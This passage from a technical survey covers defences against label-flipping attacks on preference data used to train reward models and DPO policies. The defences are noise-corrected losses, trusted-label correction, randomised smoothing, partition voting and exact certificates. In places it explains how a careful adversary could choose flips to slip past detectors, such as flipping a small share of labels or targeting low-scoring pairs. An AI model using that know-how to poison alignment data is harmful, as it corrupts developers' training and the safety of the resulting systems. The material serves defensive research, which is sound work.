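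*PLC-DPO* also reports tests in which 5% to 30% of labels were flipped at random. On two data sets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, the method performed about as well as DPO when no labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, it won 72.3% and 69.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same labels. ROPO, an earlier method that combines a modified loss with filtering, did almost as well.

The third weight rises only slightly when annotators honestly disagree. On MultiPref it averaged 0.081 for pairs on which the annotators agreed, 0.090 for pairs on which they split and 0.100 for pairs they most often judged a "tie". A disputed pair therefore still trains the model mostly towards preferring one response over the other.

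### When flips have already moved the model

All three methods work best when the model has learned the right preference despite the flipped labels. Random flips often allow this because they shrink the signed sum without changing its direction much. Targeted flips can change what the model learns, and the model will then classify the flipped labels as correct.

For a linear model, this follows from the condition for the minimum. Without a penalty, training ends when the differences between the predicted and recorded labels, weighted by any feature, sum to zero. If an adversary's flips consistently favour longer responses, for example, the trained weights already fit that bias. The remaining differences then show no overall bias, and the model can only be used to flag individual labels that look unusual.

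In the earlier example of 300 pairs with nearly the same difference vector, suppose no other pairs affect the model's prediction for the group. Without a correction, the model learns to predict $f$, the share of recorded labels that favour the first response. With RE-PO's reliability held at 0.9, repeated updates instead settle at the probability $p$ for which $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = f$.

| Honest share for the first response | Majority labels flipped | Recorded share | Share learned with RE-PO | Share after flipping every label the model disputes |
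|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 80% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 100% | 200 | 33.3% | 29.2% | 0% |
| 70% | 0 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| 70% | 90 | 40% | 37.5% | 0% |

Both corrections help when everyone agrees and the adversary has flipped a minority of the labels. When flipped labels are the majority, both move the model further in the adversary's direction. RE-PO does less damage because it changes the labels only partly.

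Cao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their proof that the method recovers each annotator's true reliability assumes that the model's probabilities are already correct, and they warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. They started from instruction-tuned models, which already had sensible preferences. But DPO measures the margin relative to the reference policy, so every $p_i$ is 0.5 at the start. A log-linear policy with fixed features then learns which responses people prefer only from the possibly corrupted labels.

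Estimating a separate reliability for each annotator could expose someone who flips labels everywhere. But a careful adversary could label 950 pairs honestly and flip 50. Even if the method recognised every flip, that annotator would still have a reliability of 95%.

*PLC-DPO* contains the most direct evidence that the pattern of flips matters. When random flips affected 20% of the labels, the average value of $q_{\text{flip}}$ was 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for the others. A second experiment concentrated the flips on what the paper calls hard pairs:

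| Share of labels flipped | Average $q_{\text{flip}}$, flipped pairs | Average $q_{\text{flip}}$, other pairs | Chance that a flipped pair ranks above another pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.275 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.179 | 0.354 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.401 | 0.421 | 49% |
| 30% | 0.554 | 0.434 | 59% |

At the lowest rate, the method rated the flipped labels as more trustworthy than the untouched ones. The paper notes that the untouched labels include natural errors, which helps to explain their high average score but not why the flipped pairs scored so low. These flips weren't made to serve an attacker's goal, but an attacker would have good reason to look for pairs that also score low when flipped.

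### Features that a second model has checked

A judge that was not trained on the suspect labels could avoid the circularity. The safety-feature filter of Shi and colleagues is partly independent of those labels. Its sparse autoencoder produces 16,384 features, and GPT-4o rates those that look most relevant from 1 to 5 by how closely they relate to safety. In a check on 500 random features, human ratings matched GPT-4o's more than 80% of the time.

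For each response, the filter adds up the activity of the safe features, subtracts that of the unsafe ones and divides by the response's length. It then subtracts the rejected response's result from the preferred one's to get the pair's score. A strongly negative score suggests that the labeller preferred the less safe response. A defender could flip the labels of such pairs instead of deleting them.

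One pair with a score of −2.28 looks like a real error. A user asked how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught, and the preferred response gave advice on covering one's tracks. The score can also be wrong. Another pair scored −1.39 even though its label was sensible. The user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the labeller preferred writing advice to a refusal.

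The filter uses GPT-4o only to decide whether a feature concerns safety. It then uses the preference labels to decide whether the feature is safe or unsafe, counting it as safe if it is more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. An adversary who flipped most of the comparisons in which a feature is active could reverse that classification, and the filter would then begin to delete correct labels. Asking GPT-4o whether the feature is safe or unsafe as well would remove this dependence on the labels with little extra work.

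### Trusted labels and outside judges

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted set to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. Corrupted labels alone are generally not enough to estimate this, because a flipped label looks the same as honest disagreement.

Their method, published in October 2026, handles labels on single responses, such as "helpful" or "not helpful", and they leave pairs to future work. For each example $x$, a small network estimates $\mu(x)$, the probability that a positive label became negative, and $\nu(x)$, the probability of the opposite change. With labels recorded as $r$ = 1 or 0, it computes the corrected value

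$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu(x)}{1 - \mu(x) - \nu(x)}.$$

Individual values can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but with the right flip rates they average to the true share of positive labels. Training adjusts the estimated flip rates until the corrected examples resemble the trusted ones, as measured by optimal transport, the smallest total distance that one set of points must move to match another. The reward model then learns from all the labels with a loss that corrects for these rates.

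Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest. The probability of a flip varied from one example to another, according to the predictions of a model trained on clean labels. They measured how much of the variation in the clean test labels each reward model explained ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect):

| Data set | No correction | Best method without trusted labels | CleanRM |
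|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.458 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.769 | 0.803 |

Most of the improvement was therefore possible without trusted labels. The gains carried over to reinforcement learning, where the safety score of a Qwen3-8B model on the HarmBench test rose from 0.665 to 0.794. Pan and colleagues also varied the average flip rate from 5% to 20%, and accuracy stayed fairly stable.

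Trusted labels should matter more against targeted flips. If adapted to pairs, the method could in principle recover the group in which an adversary flipped 200 of 300 unanimous labels, which a method that uses only the recorded majority cannot do. The flips all go one way, so the right estimates are $\mu$ = 2/3 and $\nu$ = 0. Each of the 100 remaining positive labels then counts as 3 and each flipped label as 0, which gives the correct average of 1.

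As with influence filters, the trusted set must contain enough pairs of the attacked kind. Suppose flipped labels have lowered the model's estimated preference rate for some type of comparison from 70% to 60%. Among 100 trusted labels of that type, about 70 should be in favour instead of 60, a gap of roughly two standard deviations. If such comparisons make up 1% of the data, a randomly chosen trusted set needs about 10,000 pairs to include 100 of them. CleanRM's trusted share of 5% would be 8,000 pairs in a data set of 160,000. A defender who suspects a particular topic can collect far fewer trusted pairs, but an adversary may choose a topic that nobody suspects.

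Clean preference labels are also expensive. An expert can confirm that an email is spam, but reliably estimating a 70–30 split in preferences requires many people's opinions. Pan and colleagues suggest expert checks or repeated annotation, and acknowledge that this may be expensive in some fields.

Using an existing model as the judge is cheaper. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares reward models trained on the suspect data with two outside judges: GPT-4o, which scores both responses, and a committee of public reward models, which vote on each label. Flipped labels in a newly collected data set cannot influence either judge, but some committee members may have been trained on the labels in an older public data set.

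An outside judge also replaces the labellers' preferences with its own. *PLC-DPO* reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a sample of 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs without added flips. A defender who followed that model would change all of those labels, even though nobody had attacked the data. An independent judge's ranking may also be of little use. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose the 4% of pairs to delete, the smaller reward model's safety score rose by only 0.3 points, far less than with their feature-based filter. If developers trust a judge enough to overrule the labellers routinely, they may not need the labellers.

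### Flips used in the tests

None of these experiments applied a correction to data that an adversary had corrupted with a particular goal:

| Source | Flips tested | Use of targeted flips |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None added; existing errors and disagreement only | None |
| Cao and colleagues | Artificial noise at several rates, to test reliability estimates | None |
| *PLC-DPO* | Random flips and flips of hard pairs, both at 5% to 30% | None with a chosen goal |
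| Pan and colleagues | Flips whose probability varies by example, averaging 5% to 20% in one test | None |
| Shi and colleagues | Random and targeted flips, 0.5% to 5% | As an attack only, with no correction afterwards |

By contrast, Yang and colleagues tested their defence against a targeted attack that flipped 30% of the labels. Their method removes or downweights pairs according to how much harm flipping their labels could do, so it doesn't need to identify the wrong labels.

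## Randomised smoothing and voting over training sets

Some defences leave the wrong labels in the training data. For each prediction, they give a number $r$ and a certificate, which is a proven guarantee that flipping any $r$ or fewer training labels would not have changed the prediction.

The defender can compute $r$ from the corrupted data. If the adversary flipped at most $r$ labels, the clean labels are within $r$ flips of the recorded ones, so a model trained on the clean labels would have made the same prediction.

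### Smoothing over the labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certificate against poisoning that applies to individual predictions. Randomised smoothing already protected trained image classifiers from small changes to their input by adding random noise to the image many times and taking the majority prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues added the noise to the training labels instead.

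Randomised smoothing treats training and one prediction as a single function, which takes the list of training labels, fits a model and returns the model's yes-or-no answer for one new input. The smoothed classifier gives the answer this function is more likely to return when each training label is flipped independently with probability $q$. Let $p$ be the probability of that answer.

Suppose an adversary changes $r$ labels before the noise is added. The noise makes the two lists of labels harder to tell apart. For a label the adversary changed, one list gives +1 with probability $1-q$ and the other with probability $q$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is $(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$ for that label. The noise is independent across labels, so the total divergence is

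$$r\,(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

To overturn the prediction, the adversary has to bring its probability down from $p$ to one half. That requires a divergence of at least $-\tfrac12\log(4p(1-p))$, which is the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. Training and predicting only process the labels, so they cannot increase the divergence. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

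$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

For a prediction with $p$ = 0.99, the adversary needs a total divergence of 1.61:

| Noise $q$ | Divergence per flip | Bound on $r$ | Flips certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 4.76 | 4 |

The table holds $p$ fixed, but in practice more noise also lowers $p$. For example, suppose a prediction depends on a simple count of 10,000 labels, with 6,000 favouring one answer and 4,000 the other. As in the earlier example of random flips, noise of 10% leaves an expected lead of 1,600. At 30% the expected lead is only 800 and the typical deviation rises from 60 to 92, so the noise alone is much more likely to overturn the majority. The best $q$ balances the two effects.

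The formula is also conservative. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a slower combinatorial calculation that certifies roughly twice as many flips for the same $p$.

### Avoiding repeated training

Taken literally, smoothing means training a new model for every random draw of labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using least squares on fixed features. With labels of 0 or 1 collected in a vector $y$, and the training features in a matrix $X$, the model's output for a new input with features $h$ is

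$$\alpha \cdot y, \qquad \alpha = X\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} h.$$

The model predicts 1 if the output is at least one half. The weights $\alpha$ depend on the features and the penalty $\lambda$ but not on the labels, so they can be computed once and used for every noisy copy. The output is then a weighted sum of independent random labels, and a Chernoff bound, a standard bound on the tails of such sums, gives a lower bound on $p$. The method needs no random sampling, and its certificates hold with certainty.

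A strict guarantee also needs a $\lambda$ that the adversary cannot influence. Rosenfeld and colleagues set $\lambda$ with a formula that includes a variance estimated from the labels, and flipping a label would change that variance slightly. A defender can avoid this by fixing $\lambda$ in advance.

The results are six years old, but the experiments resemble a linear reward model on frozen features. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of label flips. They trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 images, using features from a network trained without images of either. A fairly crude attack on an undefended model could change more than 99% of test predictions with at most 23 flips each. The smoothed classifier, with $q$ = 0.0001, had a certified accuracy of 81.3%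 at 23 flips. An adversary would need more than four times as many flips, over 5% of the labels, to bring this below 50%.

The attack could pick a different set of 23 labels to flip for each test image, so its success does not show that any single set of flips would ruin the undefended model. The certificate covers this stronger adversary, who can change the flips for each image.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stayed at 50% or more with up to 175 flipped labels, or 0.35% of the 50,000 training labels. For this data set, Rosenfeld and colleagues used features learned without labels and set $q$ to 0.12. Lower noise generally worked better on the harder data sets, where a few flips were enough to change a prediction.

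The smoothed classifier was less accurate than the undefended network even without an attack. On the handwritten digits 1 and 7, it was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for the undefended network, so it made about six times as many errors. Part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from replacing the network's usual training with least squares rather than from the noise.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

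Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained larger certificates without adding noise. They split the training data into $k$ separate parts, trained one model on each, and took a vote over the models' predictions. Each label belongs to only one part, so flipping it can change at most one vote.

The version for label flips sorts the inputs without using their labels and assigns them to the parts in turn, so an adversary cannot move an example to another part by changing its label. All the models share features learned from all the inputs without using labels, and each is trained only on the labels in its own part.

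Let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the winning answer and $n_2$ the number for the runner-up. Changing one vote can narrow the gap by two, so the result is safe for

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

flips if a tie goes to the original winner. Otherwise the numerator is one smaller. If 700 of 1,000 models prefer one answer and 300 the other, 200 flips could at worst produce a tie. The certificate is 200 or 199, depending on the rule for ties.

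Levine and Feizi reported the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%:

| Data set | Parts | Flips certified for half the test set | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 485 | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% | 57.7% |

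The figure for CIFAR-10 was 392, compared with 175 for smoothing. Accuracy also stayed higher than with smoothing, which had an ordinary accuracy below 60% on the full MNIST data set.

Much of the vote's accuracy comes from the shared features. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model learned from 50 labels, yet the vote was right 89% of the time. When each model had to learn its features from its own part, the vote was right only 44.5% of the time. Levine and Feizi needed this version, without shared features, to protect against an adversary who can also alter the images.

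With $k$ models the certificate cannot exceed $k/2$, so large certificates need many models, each trained on little data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by training several models on each example, with the models chosen so that the overlap between their training sets improves the certificates.

### Exact certificates

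The vote-margin certificate assumes that flipping one label is enough to control a model's vote. This is true in the worst case, but an adversary may need dozens of flips to control a model trained on thousands of labels. The certificate therefore gives only a lower limit on the number of flips an adversary needs, as does smoothing, while an exact certificate gives the number itself.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, derived the first exact certificate for neural networks against label flips. A very wide network trained with hinge loss behaves like a support vector machine with a fixed kernel, a measure of similarity between examples. Finding the best attack normally means solving one problem inside another, since every choice of flips leads to a different trained model. For a support vector machine, Sabanayagam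 and colleagues could merge the two problems into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of labels, so they worked with graph data with only 10 or 20 labelled examples per class.

They computed individual and collective certificates. For individual certificates, the adversary can choose the best flips against each prediction separately, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' work. For collective certificates, the adversary must choose one set of flips for the whole test set, and the certificate gives the largest number of predictions the adversary could change. On one set of linked research papers with 20% of the labels flipped, no prediction had an individual certificate, but any single set of flips would have left more than 40% of the predictions unchanged, though the collective certificate does not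 identify which ones.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the exact calculation fast enough for ordinary image data sets. They showed that if a support vector machine is regularised strongly enough, every training example gets the same weight whatever the labels are. With two classes, the prediction for a new input $t$ is then the sign of

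$$\sum_i y_i\,Q(t,i),$$

where $Q(t,i)$ is the kernel's similarity between $t$ and training example $i$. Flipping a label reverses the sign of one term. The best attack is to flip the terms that contribute most to the prediction, starting with the largest, until the sum changes sign. Sorting the terms takes about $n\log n$ steps for $n$ labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues showed that the same argument works for kernel ridge regression, which fits the labels by penalised least squares.

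They also combined exact certificates with voting, by calculating how many flips each model in the vote can actually withstand. Fewer, larger parts then often did better:

| Data set | Few parts | Median flips certified | Many parts | Median flips certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

These figures come from kernel regression with a fairly strong penalty. With a very weak penalty, splitting the data into more parts helped. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same type. On CIFAR-10, some of a single model's correct predictions were certified against 1,000 label flips (2% of the labels), whereas voting over 1,000 parts cannot certify any prediction against more than 500 flips.

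That is good evidence that splitting the data can lose robustness the model already has. It does not show that 10 parts is the best choice in general, since Levine and Feizi's models reached a median of 392 with 1,000 parts. The strong penalties needed for these results can reduce ordinary accuracy.

### Certifying one comparison

Whether a reward model scores response A higher than response B is a yes-or-no prediction that depends on the training labels. With fixed features, smoothing and voting can therefore certify this prediction in the same way as the class of an image.

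If each pair is stored with the preferred response first, flipping its label swaps the two responses. That could move the pair to another part of the training set and change two votes instead of one. The defender should therefore order the two responses without using the label, for example alphabetically, before sorting the pairs. Levine and Feizi also assume that no input appears twice, so if several people judge the same pair, each copy needs an identifier assigned before labelling.

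The sorting argument also carries over. The derivation below applies it to ridge regression on difference vectors, a case that no published work seems to have treated for preference labels. Ridge regression chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \theta\cdot d_i)^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The solution is

$$\theta = M\sum_i y_i d_i = MS, \qquad M = \Big(\sum_i d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

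The matrix $M$ contains no labels, because $d_i d_i^\top$ is the same for $d_i$ and $-d_i$. The labels enter only through the signed sum $S$. Now let $t$ be the difference vector of the comparison to certify, the features of A minus those of B. The model's score for A minus its score for B is

$$s = t\cdot\theta = \sum_i y_i\,(t^\top M d_i).$$

This is a sum with one term per label. Suppose $s$ is positive, so the model prefers A. Flipping a label with term $a_i$ changes $s$ by $-2a_i$, so the adversary reverses the preference with the fewest flips by flipping the labels with the largest terms first, until those terms add up to more than $s/2$. No other choice of the same number of labels could reduce $s$ by more.

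For example, let five labels contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to 1.0:

| Terms flipped | New score difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | A preferred |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | Tie |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | −0.6 | B preferred |

Reversing the preference takes exactly two flips. One flip can produce a tie, so the certificate is 1 if a tie leaves A as the answer and 0 if a tie counts as a change. Flipping the label with the negative term would only strengthen the preference for A.

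The calculation takes little compute. The defender computes $M$ once, and with 160,000 pairs and 384 features, each comparison then takes about 61 million multiplications and one sort.

The result is even simpler for strongly regularised support vector machines. If the similarity between two pairs is the product $t\cdot d_i$, the sum that Mohgaonkar and colleagues sort becomes $t\cdot S$, so the model ranks responses directly by the signed sum.

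### How large the certificates are

The guarantees differ considerably in size. As an example, suppose 10,000 labels have equal influence on a comparison, with 6,000 for A and 4,000 for B. The smoothing figures use the formula above with a Chernoff bound on $p$, and the voting figures assume that the labels are distributed randomly among the parts.

| Method | Flips certified |
|---|---|
| Smoothing, $q$ = 0.3 | 53 |
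| Smoothing, $q$ = 0.1 | 94 |
| Smoothing, $q$ = 0.01 | 220 |
| Smoothing, $q$ = 0.0001 | 353 |
| Voting, 99 parts of 101 labels | About 47 |
| Voting, 909 parts of 11 labels | About 230 |
| Sorting | 999 |

All of these methods prefer A, and 1,000 flips would produce an exact tie in the count. As $q$ approaches zero, the number given by the smoothing formula approaches half the true number but never reaches it. Very low noise also makes $1-p$ so small that Rosenfeld and colleagues needed high-precision arithmetic, and they found the calculation too slow for $q$ below about 0.0001.

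There is therefore little reason to use smoothing or voting for a linear reward model on fixed features if ridge regression fits the preferences well enough. Ridge regression also handles honest disagreement reasonably well. If 70% of annotators prefer A among many similar pairs, the average label is 0.4, and a weakly penalised model with suitable features will predict about 0.4. A vote among models exaggerates the split, as a vote among neighbours does, so the share of models that rank A higher is useful for the certificate but not as a probability.

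Voting can also produce cyclic preferences when there are more than two responses. Suppose three reward models rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a larger vote, all three majorities could be certified, but no set of reward scores agrees with all of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs scores, so a developer cannot simply replace the reward model with the vote.

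In the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted score is not a sum of one term per label, because changing a label also changes the slope of the logistic function at the other pairs. Smoothing and voting still apply, but they require training many models. Sorting is only an approximation, which becomes accurate when the penalty is so strong that the weights are nearly proportional to the signed sum.

An attack can at least show that a Bradley-Terry ranking is fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tests whether deleting a small share of the comparisons on a public leaderboard would reorder the leading models. The method uses an approximation to find influential comparisons, removes them and fits the ranking again. A change in the order proves that the ranking is fragile, but the method cannot certify that a ranking is robust, because the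 search may have missed a set of comparisons whose removal would change the order. Flipping a label moves the signed sum twice as far as deleting the pair, so an adversary who can flip labels might need to alter even fewer comparisons.

Honest disagreement also makes certificates smaller. For the earlier group of 300 nearly identical pairs, the sorting argument gives the same counts as a simple majority, so reversing a 60–40 split takes only about a fifth as many flips as reversing a unanimous preference. A comparison may therefore have a small certificate only because people disagree about it.

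### Published certificates for models trained on feedback

The closest published certificate for a reward model is by Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. They studied a model that learns from a stream of feedback, where each new example has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary. The adversary can watch the model and choose each corrupted example, including its features, in response. Their certificate is an upper limit on the model's long-run average loss under any such attack.

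One of their experiments trained a linear reward model on fixed BERT features of the HelpSteer data set, where people rate single responses for qualities such as helpfulness. The certificates showed that some learning rates and penalties left the model much more exposed than others, so a defender could use the certificates to choose safer settings.

The method could probably handle preference pairs. In the basic version, Bose and colleagues multiply each feature vector by its label, and a signed difference vector $y\,d$ could replace that product. They use the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-\theta\cdot z)$, which is at least 1 whenever the model misclassifies an example. A certified average loss of 0.3 would therefore mean the model gets at most 30% of comparisons wrong on average. But it would not guarantee that any particular comparison is right, and a targeted attack may need the model to get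 only a few wrong.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify language model output against training-data poisoning. They train separate models on disjoint parts of the data, which may be preference pairs, and choose each token by vote. If the leading token has at least $2k+1$ more votes than the runner-up, changing $k$ training examples cannot alter the choice.

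An adversary often wants a particular harmful output rather than any change at all. Suppose 100 models give 70 votes to one token, 20 to another and 5 to a harmful one. The usual rule guarantees that the leading token still wins after any 24 votes change. To make the harmful token win, the adversary has to move 33 votes to it from the leader. Ghitu and Wicker give an algorithm for this calculation with any number of tokens.

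Certificates for single tokens do not simply combine into one for a sentence, because each assumes that the earlier tokens are unchanged. An adversary who can alter the second token invalidates the certificate for the fifth. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify whole sequences. In their tests on preference-based training, they could guarantee that the first eight tokens of a response would stay the same. They also report that models trained by supervised fine-tuning had stronger certificates than those trained with DPO.

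The defence also reduced the success rate of actual attacks that use a trigger from 40–48% to below 6%. Its main drawback is that every model in the vote has to run for each token. Training only part of each model reduced the resulting delay but weakened the guarantees.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, give a certificate with a similar purpose, but for changes to the weights of a trained reward model's linear head rather than to labels. They calculate how far these weights could move before a response changed from better to worse than the average of the responses sampled for the same prompt, or the reverse. During reinforcement learning, they give less influence to responses with a small margin.

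Turning that distance into a certificate against label flips would require a bound on how far $K$ flips can move the head. For ridge regression, one flip moves the weights by $2\lVert M d_i\rVert$, so the sum of the $K$ largest such values is a bound. It would usually be looser than the result from sorting, because it ignores whether the flips all push the comparison in the same direction.

### From comparisons to a policy

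Certificates for single comparisons do not certify a trained policy. They guarantee which response scores higher, but not by how much. In the five-label example, an adversary can reduce the score difference from 1.0 to zero by flipping one label, without reversing the order. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward, so the policy could change even if every ordering stayed the same.

For ridge regression, the defender can also bound the score difference, which after $K$ flips is still at least $s$ minus twice the sum of the $K$ largest positive terms. But the language model generates new responses throughout training, and these depend on the rewards it has already received, so the defender cannot list all the relevant comparisons in advance. DPO has no separate scorer to certify, although smoothing or voting could certify the difference between its log-ratios for two given responses.

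Certifying a whole policy needs a different approach. Yang and colleagues give conditions that rule out attacks aimed at one target policy, whereas a certificate for a comparison holds whatever the adversary's aim but protects only that comparison. In their work on trimming, Yang and colleagues bound how far label flips can move the policy.

The features also must not depend on labels that may have been flipped. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn against learning them from possibly corrupted labels, and Levine and Feizi use only the unlabelled inputs. A reward head fails this requirement if developers have already tuned the underlying language model on the same preference pairs. The sorting calculation would still give a number, but it would account only for the flips' effect on the head, not on the features.

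A certificate can also protect a wrong answer. If an adversary has flipped 200 labels in a group of 300 pairs whose labels were unanimous, the recorded labels favour the wrong response by 200 to 100. Sorting certifies this wrong preference against 49 further flips. A defender who assumed a budget of 40 flips would trust the result, while one who assumed 200 would correctly conclude that it has no guarantee.

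Realistic attacks may corrupt more labels than most certificates cover. Median certificates on image data cover roughly 0.4% to 1% of the labels. In tests by Wu and colleagues, an attack on a language-model reward model needed 0.3%, slightly less than these certificates cover. Complete success against a linear model on product reviews, however, took 10%. If a defender must allow for 10% of labels being wrong, only comparisons with a very clear majority are likely to keep a certificate.

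## Loss functions that allow for a flip rate

A defender who expects 10% or 30% of the labels to be wrong can't rely on certificates that cover about 1% of them. The defender can instead assume a flip rate and build it into the training loss, which allows them to keep every pair without working out which labels are wrong.

### A corrected loss with the right average

The method comes from classification. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, assumed that the defender knows the rate of random flips. Let $\ell(y)$ be the model's loss on an example if its label is $y$, and let the flip rate $e$ be below 50%. For a recorded label $\tilde y$, the defender replaces the ordinary loss with

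$$\hat\ell(\tilde y) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\tilde y) - e\,\ell(-\tilde y)}{1-2e}.$$

At a flip rate of 30%, the weights are 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 on the recorded label and −0.3/0.4 = −0.75 on its opposite.

To see why this works, write $a$ for the loss on the true label and $b$ for the loss on the opposite one. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-e$ and flipped with probability $e$, so the average corrected loss is

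$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)a - e\,b\big] + e\big[(1-e)b - e\,a\big]}{1-2e} = \frac{\big[(1-e)^2 - e^2\big]a}{1-2e} = a.$$

The terms in $b$ cancel, and $(1-e)^2 - e^2$ equals $1-2e$. The corrected loss on any one example is usually wrong, but over many examples the errors average out.

Subtracting a loss can create new problems. The corrected hinge loss is not convex in general, so training may stop at a poor solution. The logistic loss stays convex. If $z$ is positive when the model agrees with the recorded label, the loss on that label is $-\log\sigma(z)$ and the loss on the opposite label is larger by exactly $z$. The corrected loss is therefore

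$$-\log\sigma(z) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,z.$$

With 40% of the labels flipped, this loss reached 98.5% accuracy on artificial data that a straight line can separate. It did less well on small real data sets. On 270 heart-disease records, accuracy was 83% with 20% of the labels flipped and 57% with 40%. Natarajan and colleagues compared it with other noise-tolerant classifiers but not with ordinary logistic regression, so the gain from the correction is unclear. On another artificial data set, an uncorrected support vector machine lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when they flipped 40% of the labels.

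### Conservative and robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the correction to preference pairs. With $z$ as the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, their robust DPO minimises

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-e)\log\sigma(z) + e\log\sigma(-z)}{1-2e}.$$

They compared it with conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023. Conservative DPO uses label smoothing, meaning that each recorded preference counts as $1-e$ of a vote for the preferred response and $e$ of a vote for the other:

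$$L_{\text{conservative}} = -(1-e)\log\sigma(z) - e\log\sigma(-z).$$

The change of sign has a large effect. Let $p = \sigma(z)$ be the policy's probability for the recorded preference. In ordinary DPO, the pair pulls the policy towards the preferred response with a weight of $1-p$. Chowdhury and colleagues show that conservative DPO subtracts $e$ from this weight and robust DPO adds $e/(1-2e)$. At a flip rate of 30%:

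| Probability of the recorded preference | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.29 | 0.76 |

Conservative DPO raises the probability to 70% and pulls the policy back if it goes higher. Robust DPO keeps pushing the probability up however well the policy already fits the pair. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that it also pushes harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, and they rely on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones.

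In their main test, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs. They dropped pairs whose sentiment scores were close, then flipped 40% of the remaining labels at random. A separate sentiment classifier scored the reviews, with a maximum of about 1:

| Training data and loss | Trained with DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
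| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

When Llama-2-7B was trained on HH-RLHF without added flips, the increase in win rate over the starting model was 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with conservative DPO and 51.2% with robust DPO. The order was the same for GPT-2-large, with smaller differences. Robust DPO also moves the policy further from its starting point, so its larger gains may not come from correcting wrong labels.

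### How the two losses change a single flip

With a log-linear policy, the effect of one flip follows directly from the weights. A pair contributes the gradient $-\beta\,y\,d$ times its weight. A flip reverses $y\,d$ and turns $p$ into $1-p$, so the gradient shifts by $\beta\,y\,d$ times the sum of the weights before and after:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{DPO:}\quad & (1-p) + p = 1\\
\text{Conservative:}\quad & (1-p-e) + (p-e) = 1-2e\\
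\text{Robust:}\quad & 1 + \frac{2e}{1-2e} = \frac{1}{1-2e}
\end{aligned}$$

At a flip rate of 30%, conservative DPO multiplies the shift by 0.4 and robust DPO multiplies it by 2.5. The policy's current weights cancel, as they do in ordinary DPO, so the labels still act only through the signed sum, which each loss multiplies by its factor. Patrini and colleagues derived the equivalent rescaling for linear classifiers.

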